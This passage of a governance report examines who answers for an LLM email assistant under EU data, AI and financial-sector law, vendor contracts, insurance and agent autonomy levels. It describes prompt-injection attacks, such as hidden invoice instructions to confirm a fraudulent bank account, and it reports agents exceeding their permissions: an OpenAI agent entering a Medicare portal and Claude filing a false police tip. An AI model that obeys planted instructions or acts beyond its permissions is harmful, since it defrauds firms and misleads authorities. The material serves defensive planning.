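If the vendor does clearly exclude recruitment, a firm that uses the system for it anyway could take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. This can happen when a company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the personnel department used the email assistant to rank applicants although Microsoft had ruled that out, the firm might be answerable for the system's design and testing, neither of which it can see. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens, so it is unclear whether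 one recruiter's habit would be enough. The firm should tell its personnel department not to use the assistant this way.

#### The parts of the AI Act that apply now

The AI literacy duty applies to every deployer, including a firm that only uses an email summariser. Since July 2026 the firm has had to take measures that support its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin (2026) advises keeping training records rather than certifying each person. An hour teaching the accounts department when to open the original email would be a good use of training time, and the firm could show a regulator the record.

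The transparency rules have less effect on an internal summariser. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to generated text. Vendors of products already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A firm that offers its customers a chatbot should check that the notice appears, especially if its own staff built the chatbot.

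A deploying company's regulator can also depend on which product it uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now has sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That seems to cover Gemini in Google Workspace, but probably not Copilot features that run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which would fall to national authorities. The AI Office can investigate deployers as well as providers, so a firm using both products could have two supervisors.

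### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the law with the most immediate consequences for an email assistant. The EU's amendments to the AI Act did not affect it. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The example firm is normally the controller for the contents of its mailboxes, with Microsoft as the processor.

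Article 28 allows the firm to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and requires a contract that limits them to the firm's documented instructions. If Microsoft passes the data to another processor, Microsoft remains fully liable to the firm for what that company does. This rule is clearer than anything in the voluntary responsibility models. If personal data leaks from another company's computers running the underlying model, the firm can hold Microsoft to its contract without first working out what went wrong there.

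The instructions may also matter when a setting fails. In January 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails that administrators had configured it to exclude. A lawyer could argue that a DLP rule is a documented instruction and that Microsoft processed the emails in breach of it. Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see. That addresses a claim of disclosure, but doesn't fully address a claim that Microsoft breached its instructions.

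Article 32 requires both the controller and the processor to have security measures appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing them. The firm therefore can't leave all security to Microsoft, and its own responsibilities include the permissions on the payroll folder. The tests described earlier, of the filter and the log, would be good evidence that the firm takes this duty seriously.

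#### When the firm must report a leak

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the controller must usually tell those affected too.

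In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law that would lengthen the period to 96 hours and end the requirement to report less serious breaches. The July 2026 regulation didn't make those changes.

These rules help explain why customers heard nothing about EchoLeak for five months. The duty to notify covers breaches, not flaws that could cause them. If Microsoft was right that no customer was affected, it had no breach to report. A firm that wants to hear about serious flaws earlier has to ask for that in its contract.

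The false invoice probably falls outside the duty as well, because a firm could lose $100,000 to bank details an attacker planted in a summary without any personal data leaking or changing. But if the assistant sends one payroll file to an outsider, the firm may have 72 hours to report it, even if it loses no money.

A firm that breaks the rules on processors, security or notification can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People harmed by an infringement can also claim compensation. If the firm and its processor are both responsible, a claimant can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can then recover the other's share.

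### What boards answer for

Two EU laws make an organisation's leaders answer for its cybersecurity. The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, health and food. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve and oversee the organisation's cybersecurity measures and take training. National law must allow the state to hold those bodies liable when the organisation breaks the rules on these measures, though the details differ by country.

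The measures must cover supplier security, so a board can't treat the email assistant as Microsoft's concern alone. But nobody expects directors to approve each summary feature. A board could reasonably approve the policy on AI assistants and ask twice a year for test results, incidents and refused security requests. The example firm has enough staff to come under NIS2, but the directive applies only if the firm works in one of the listed sectors.

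Banks, insurers and other financial companies have a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for the company's technology risk. Under Article 28, a financial company remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology. DORA also comes closer than the AI Act to prescribing an internal structure, because it requires companies to separate the people who manage technology risk, those who control it and those who audit it, using the three lines model or something similar.

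Deadlines for reporting an incident vary widely. In the US, banks must report a serious breach within 36 hours, while regulators promise to report leaks of banks' data from their own systems within 72 hours, a deadline that is not enforceable (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any controller with a reportable personal data breach | 72 hours after becoming aware |
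| NIS2 | Covered organisations with a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| DORA | Financial companies with a major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| US banking rule | Banks with a serious incident | 36 hours |

An analyst who spots a leak on Friday evening may therefore have to reach the person who decides on notification before Saturday evening. NIS2 can also cover severe financial loss, so a false payment might be reportable under it even when GDPR doesn't apply, though a single payment of $100,000 may be too small to count as severe for a firm of 2,000 people.

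### How standards assign roles

Standards organisations mostly tell companies to assign AI roles without specifying who should hold them. The table compares documents, all voluntary, that a firm is likely to see in a vendor's sales material or a customer's questionnaire.

| Document | What it covers | Who gets which role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST (2023) | Managing AI risk in any organisation | The organisation documents roles, and its executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
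| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 5.3 (2023) | A management system for AI that outside auditors can certify | Top management assigns roles, including one for meeting the standard and one for reporting on performance |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | Security across an AI system's life | Developers, system operators and data custodians each have duties under 13 principles |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The UK code's principles as a European standard | Much the same roles as the UK code |
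| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, commitment 8 | Providers of the most powerful models | The provider allocates risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance |

NIST puts these duties in its Govern function, which covers policies, people and culture. It also tells organisations to plan for failures in AI systems they buy. The guidance is sensible, but the example firm could comply by writing "the executive team is responsible for AI risk", and an analyst who saw a suspicious summary still wouldn't know whom to ring.

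ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign authority as well as responsibility, which is its best feature. An annex adds that the organisation should divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers. But an auditor can certify a firm that has given every role to the wrong person, as long as the firm has assigned and communicated the roles as the standard requires. A vendor's certificate is likewise evidence that the vendor manages AI in an orderly way, but a buyer can learn little from it about how many planted emails get past the vendor's filter.

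The UK code is the most useful of these for the three jobs because it deals with particular security tasks. Under the code, system operators log what the system and its users do, and analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. This fills a gap in CoSAI, which never separates writing a log from reading it. It is hard to decide who Copilot's system operator is, because the code uses the term for an organisation that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure, and Copilot runs mostly within Microsoft's. Microsoft writes the log and the firm can read it, so the firm should treat itself as the operator when it comes to reading the log.

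Model providers have more detailed instructions about internal roles than deployers do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities in the table's last row, which resemble the three lines model with a board above it. Providers that follow the code must also give these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Deployers have no equivalent code, but the example firm could borrow the requirement on resources to address the complaint that companies make a CISO accountable without providing the means to do the job.

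### US bank guidance

For fifteen years, US banks managed the risks of their mathematical models under a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other federal regulators issued the same guidance. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the new guidance doesn't cover LLM features such as a bank's email assistant.

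The footnote that makes this exclusion still directs banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. But the guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out many of the problems of AI by themselves.

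Some of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is worth borrowing anyway. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get something changed. For bought products, it acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to check whether the product works and keep checking. A bank that buys an email assistant may likewise have to test it without seeing how it was built.

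Later in 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap. OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order of 2 October. Examiners look at who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use, along with testing, vendors and audit. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. By that test, the accounts department's assistant deserves more attention than the same assistant in marketing.

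Smaller banks may face similar questions from state examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot comes from a small claims case in Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow this. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

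In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal took Air Canada's denial of liability as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

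The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. The reasoning is hard to fault, because a company that saves money by letting software answer its customers should be responsible for the answers.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle liability for attacks, because nobody had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot. If an outsider had planted the false rule through prompt injection, the airline could have argued that it took reasonable care and that a criminal got past its defences. A court might look at whether the airline had tested the chatbot, limited what it could read, and acted on earlier warnings. Since attackers are known to succeed sometimes, the court might also ask why the airline let the chatbot make statements about refunds at all.

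The tribunal also didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. The case concerned a customer who relied on a company's public statement, whereas in the example firm's accounts department, the person reading the LLM's output is the firm's own employee. If that employee pays a stranger, the firm normally still owes the real supplier, and nothing in Moffatt shifts the loss to Microsoft.

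New EU rules on defective products count software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so they don't fill this gap. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### What vendors promise in their contracts

A firm that wants its vendor to share the cost of an attack therefore needs a contract that provides for it, which standard business terms rarely do. The 2025 terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic made the customer responsible for evaluating the model's output. Anthropic also warned customers not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. Staff can't practically follow this advice, or Microsoft's similar advice, for every summary.

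| Subject | What the standard terms usually provide | Effect after a false payment |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The customer decides whether it is accurate enough to use | The vendor will point to the employee who didn't check |
| Security | The vendor protects the customer's data and reports breaches | Little help if no data leaked |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers certain claims that its product or output infringes copyright or similar rights | None, because nobody is claiming infringement |
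| Liability cap | Most claims stop at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with no recovery of lost profits or other indirect loss | Depends on how much the firm spends |

Microsoft's terms are similar. Its Customer Copyright Commitment covers infringement claims over the output of its paid Copilot products if the customer leaves the safety filters on. Its standard customer agreement also uses a twelve-month liability cap for subscriptions. A firm that buys Copilot has its contract with Microsoft, so it will usually have no contract claim against OpenAI or Anthropic. Their terms matter directly to a firm that builds its own tool on their models.

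If the assistant costs $30 per user a month, the firm pays $720,000 a year for 2,000 users, and a liability cap at that level would cover a $100,000 loss. If only the 40 employees in accounts have it, the firm pays $14,400 a year and, under the same kind of cap, could recover no more than that. In both cases, the firm must first show that the vendor broke a promise, and a vendor that never promised to catch every planted instruction may not have broken one.

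Vendors have a fair argument for these limits. They can't see what a customer will do with a summary, and they can't take unlimited responsibility for payments of any size when the product costs a dollar a day. The argument is weaker for faults that only the vendor could have prevented, such as a DLP rule that didn't work or a log that left out entries, so a firm should concentrate its bargaining on those. It could ask for a higher cap when a documented security control fails, and for a definition of "security incident" that includes planted text in a summary as well as leaked data. If the vendor refuses, the finance director at least knows which losses the firm would have to bear.

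### Insurance

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. New standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, became available in the US in January 2026. It lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, which pays for claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use it, so otherwise similar policies may treat generative AI differently. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional advisers.

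American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage makes the risk look larger than it is, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022 and the count started from very few cases. Most firms that use an email assistant have never been sued over it. The finding about gaps in coverage is more useful to a buyer.

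A false payment usually falls under a crime or cyber policy, not general liability. Many of these policies cover payments that an employee was tricked into making, but often with a much lower limit than for other losses. Insurers may also refuse to pay unless the employee confirmed the new bank details by ringing a known number. The accounts department's rule about phoning the supplier could therefore determine both whether the firm loses the money and whether it gets it back.

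Insurance policies written for ordinary fraud may not make clear whether they cover a trick that reached the employee through an assistant's summary. An insurer could treat it as third-party fraud, a failure of the firm's software, or an excluded use of AI. The finance director should describe the invoice email to the firm's insurance broker and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay.

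## Who answers when the feature can act as well as summarise?

The deploying organisation answers to its suppliers and customers for what the assistant does, because it chose the assistant and gave it permission to act. The vendor has more to build and maintain than when the assistant only wrote summaries, because only the vendor's code can enforce the assistant's limits. The organisation also has more to decide.

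Software is usually called an agent if it chooses and carries out steps by itself, such as sending mail, editing records or buying things. The example firm's email assistant becomes one when the firm lets it reply to suppliers.

### When a misread message becomes an action

Suppose an invoice email contains hidden instructions for the model to confirm a new bank account and attach the last three purchase orders. If the assistant only summarises, the false details reach an employee, who has to open the original and ring the supplier before changing anything. An assistant that can reply might send the confirmation and the attachments before anyone at the firm has read the email.

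An assistant that can act also makes leaks easier. A summary normally stays on the employee's screen, so the EchoLeak attack had to bypass Microsoft's controls on links and images to get data out. An assistant that can send email already has a way to get data out of the company. The company therefore has to limit what the assistant can do as well as what it can read.

Reviewing the log afterwards helps most with actions that the firm can undo. The firm can reverse a change to a supplier's record until the next payment run, provided the log kept the old value. It may have a few days to cancel a purchase. But it can't reliably take back an email to another company, and the recipient may already have acted on it.

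CoSAI cites a case in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. If the chatbot had also been able to issue the sales documents, the mistake would have been much harder for the dealership to undo.

### Six levels of autonomy

CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5 on a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. The last column below applies the scale to the example firm.

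| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | The accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All the work | Give information | Summarises an email |
| L1 | Starts each action | Take single steps | Files an email when told to |
| L2 | Approves the plan | Act after approval | Sends a reply once an employee approves the draft |
| L3 | Watches it work | Act within set limits | Sends routine replies while an employee watches |
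| L4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one area | Answers supplier mail and passes on the difficult cases |
| L5 | Reviews the results afterwards | Make decisions across several areas | Negotiates terms, places orders and updates records |

CoSAI tells organisations to classify each agent, but classifying each kind of action would be safer. The same assistant could acknowledge invoices at L3 and answer questions about payment dates at L2. A single label for the whole assistant would hide its riskiest action.

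Approval at L2 is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the CSIRO experiment described earlier, people who could read the full source still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. An employee who approves drafts all day may do no better, especially if the screen shows only the draft. A reply confirming a false bank account can be polite, well written and consistent with the summary, so the employee needs to see the supplier's original email next to it.

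In *Reimagine 2026*, a report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, AWS recommends that companies start with human approval, give an agent more freedom only once it has proved reliable, and keep the option to withdraw that freedom. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, quotes the report's comparison of this approach to "probation for a new hire". AWS sells services for building agents, so it has an interest in companies eventually giving them more freedom, but the order it suggests is sensible.

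The comparison is limited because a new employee who behaves well for three months has probably met some dishonest emails and learned from them, while an agent could work perfectly for that long simply because nobody attacked it. Before moving the agent from L2 to L3, the firm should test it with planted instructions as well as count its ordinary mistakes.

### Does accountability move to the suppliers?

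CoSAI claims that accountability shifts as autonomy rises. At L0 and L1, the user or the organisation is mainly accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer, which has to build the approval step or enforce the limits. At L4 and L5, the developer shares it with the agentic provider, the company that supplies the software for planning and using tools. The organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when people step in.

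Part of this shift is justified. If the firm tells the assistant never to discuss bank details and it discusses them anyway, no employee approved the message and the firm can't fix the code. The vendor should have to explain why the limit failed, just as Microsoft should answer for the DLP rule that didn't cover Sent Items.

The claim is misleading as a description of the whole arrangement, though. Taken literally, it would let a firm reduce its own accountability by supervising the agent less. A finance director who moved the assistant from L1 to L4 to save staff time would shift much of the blame for the result to the vendor, even though the vendor had no say in the decision.

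The confusion comes partly from treating "end user or organization" as one party. An accounts employee who no longer sees each reply can't fairly be held accountable for it. The manager who removed the approval step should be, which keeps much of the accountability inside the firm.

Outsiders will also hold the firm responsible first. A supplier who receives a false confirmation from the firm's address will ring the firm, and may never have heard of the company that built the assistant. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said, and a court would probably be even less willing to excuse a company whose agent had placed an order. CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts, so its claim about accountability wouldn't protect the firm from the supplier.

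"Shared accountability" at L4 and L5 also breaks CoSAI's one-party rule. Dividing the work more finely would fix this, as with the hostile email. The agentic provider could answer for whether the stop control works, the developer for whether the assistant keeps to its limits, and the firm for whether those limits were sensible. At L5, CoSAI advises organisations to require contract clauses on accountability for the agent's decisions, but a firm should ask for them at L3, when the assistant first sends messages that nobody has approved.

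### How to stop an agent

CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to have a way for people to intervene immediately. The developer builds this mechanism, and the organisation is responsible for the policy and training on when to use it. CoSAI gives five tiers of intervention as an example.

| Tier | Action | Trigger | Response time | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Gentle correction | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Software |
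| T2 | Redirect the agent | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | "Existential risk" | Immediate | CISO or another executive |

The tiers are useful because they offer options between doing nothing and switching everything off. The response times are less practical because they get shorter as the decision moves to more senior people, who are usually harder to reach. A CISO who gets a call at dinner can't take in the problem and make a decision immediately. A firm with 2,000 staff probably also has no AI operations team.

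For the faster tiers, software should stop the agent and a person should decide whether to restart it. The example firm could have its mail system hold any outgoing reply that contains an account number. This check should run outside the assistant, as AWS also recommends, because an agent can misinterpret or work around rules written into its instructions. For the same reason, the assistant's account should not have permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

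Suppose the assistant sends 400 replies in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. About four more replies go out if staff take five minutes to stop it, and 200 if they take four hours. How quickly staff can stop an agent that sends mail largely determines how many people the firm has to ring afterwards.

CoSAI ties the amount of testing to the level of autonomy:

- **L0 and L1:** no test of the override, because people start every action.
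- **L2 and L3:** a test of the override every quarter.
- **L4 and L5:** a test of the kill switch every month or after each deployment, plus tests of the escalation procedure across all five tiers.
- **L5:** staged attacks on the agent's decision boundaries at least every quarter.

These intervals are reasonable, but "after each deployment" is ambiguous when the vendor updates the product on its own servers. The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor announces a new model. It should also count the replies that go out after someone presses stop, because queued messages may still be sent.

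### Which rows of the chart change

Seven of the twelve rows in the example firm's RACI chart change when the assistant can reply to suppliers, and the firm needs to add two rows.

| Task | Accountable | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the vendor's filter and repair it | Vendor | The vendor also enforces limits on replies and maintains the stop control |
| Set permissions, labels and the rule on outside email | CIO | Permissions also cover what the assistant may send, to whom and from which account |
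| Test the filter, the settings and the log | CISO | Security staff also test the stop control |
| Approve the assistant for accounts and accept the remaining payment risk | Finance director | Each kind of reply needs its own approval |
| Review urgent alerts and reports from staff | CISO | Analysts check held replies before they go out |
| Decide when staff must read the original | Finance director | The rule also lists emails that the assistant must leave to a person |
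| Suspend the assistant in accounts after a suspected attack | CISO | Software or any accounts employee can pause it at once |
| New: keep a list of agents and their permissions | CIO | Each agent has a named owner |
| New: correct wrong replies and warn suppliers | Finance director | Accounts staff ring everyone who received one |

The accountable executive stays the same in all seven existing rows. The main change is in timing, because checks that could wait until the next morning now have to happen before the feature sends a message.

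Any accounts employee who notices something odd should be able to pause the assistant without finding an administrator first. A needless pause would stop the replies as well as the summaries, but it would probably still do far less harm than a false payment.

The finance director should be able to bar the feature from sending some kinds of reply altogether. Automating invoice acknowledgements saves time and commits the firm to little. But the example firm confirms changes of bank details only about ten times a day, so automating those replies would save almost no time and expose the firm to its most expensive mistake.

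### Do firms know which agents they run?

None of this works for an agent the firm doesn't know it has. An employee can connect an assistant to a mailbox in a few minutes, and a vendor can update a product that the firm approved only for summaries so that it can also take actions.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 CISOs and other security executives. Only 47% were confident that they could identify every agent in their organisation, 46% that they could control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. On each measure, fewer than 30% strongly agreed. At 20% of organisations, the team that deployed an agent managed it case by case.

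Okta sells software for managing identities and access, and the report recommends its product for agents, so the company benefits when security executives feel they have lost track of them. The sample is also uneven, with a third of respondents in the UK, a quarter in Japan and only 14%, or about 43 people, in the US. Okta's finding that 12% of US respondents felt fully aligned with their board on AI risk therefore rests on about five people.

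Okta found that 26% of organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, while 55% could do it within hours. Half of the organisations that rated their own controls as advanced could do it within minutes. Their greater speed is unsurprising because Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls, but Okta presents it as a benefit of better governance.

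Firms also need to distinguish an agent's work from a person's. If the assistant sends replies from an employee's account, the log may show that the employee wrote them. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 31% of organisations let agents work under a person's identity and 68% couldn't reliably tell agents' actions from people's in their logs. The note combines vendor surveys that used different methods and was partly written with AI, so the percentages deserve little weight.

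Its figure for agents on shared service accounts, 43%, is about twice Okta's 21% for shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. The questions differ, so both figures could be right. Where agents share an account, an investigator may struggle to find out which one sent a message.

The remedy takes little work for a firm with only a few agents. Each agent should have its own account and an entry in a list that records its owner, its purpose, what it can read, what it can do and how to stop it. CoSAI also wants organisations to record the autonomy level there, and to review it quarterly from L3 upwards. Registration has to be quick, because AWS's interviewers found that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it.

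### Two warnings that came late

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unreported. In both cases the developer was running its own agent, so neither involved a customer that had bought an assistant.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

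| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

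OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The breach had been on record for weeks, but nobody had acted on it. OpenAI then took about another month to tell the agency, and sent the warning to a public tip-off inbox, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The criticism is fair, but the government was not quick either, taking nine days from receiving the email to informing the prime minister's office.

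The other incident did less damage. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

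Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for this case, since no detective read the tip. But a spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

In each case a single company built the model, ran the agent and held the records, and the people affected still waited more than eleven weeks. Buying an assistant adds a step, because the vendor would have to notice a problem and tell the firm before the firm could warn its suppliers. However, an agent that writes to regular suppliers under the firm's name will probably draw complaints sooner than one that visits random websites.

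The example firm should check random replies rather than wait for complaints. If one reply in 100 is wrong, checking 20 has about an 18% chance of finding an error. Checking 20 a day for ten working days raises the chance to about 87%. Random checks are good at finding a repeated fault but are likely to miss a single attack, so the firm still needs to hold risky replies before they go out. It should also give its vendor a security contact and make sure someone reads messages sent there the same day.

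### Teams of agents

Some products divide a task between several agents. One might read an invoice, another draft the reply and a third update the records. An experiment on such teams offers some evidence that naming an owner helps, at least when the owner is software.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on several tasks. In one, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

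The researchers designed these goals to conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so even a perfect choice of whom to treat would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

A team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, usually built a less safe program than a single agent running on the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of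 the gap between single agents and teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked for three of the five models and less consistently for the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

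This fits the case for one accountable party with the power to act, but it is weak evidence about human organisations. The agents in each team were copies of the same model, with no career or budget to protect and no colleague they were afraid to contradict. An agent that receives authority in its instructions can use it, whereas a CISO with the same authority on paper may still have to persuade a finance director who doesn't want to stop the assistant.

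The experiment is limited even as evidence about agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and had support from an Anthropic programme. Another model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how safe each finished program was, which may have influenced its labels. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

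The result is more useful for setting up agents than for drawing up an organisation chart. If the example firm's vendor uses several agents to answer suppliers, the firm should ask which agent checks the complete reply against the original email, and whether that agent can block the reply. The finance director would still answer for letting the agents write to suppliers.
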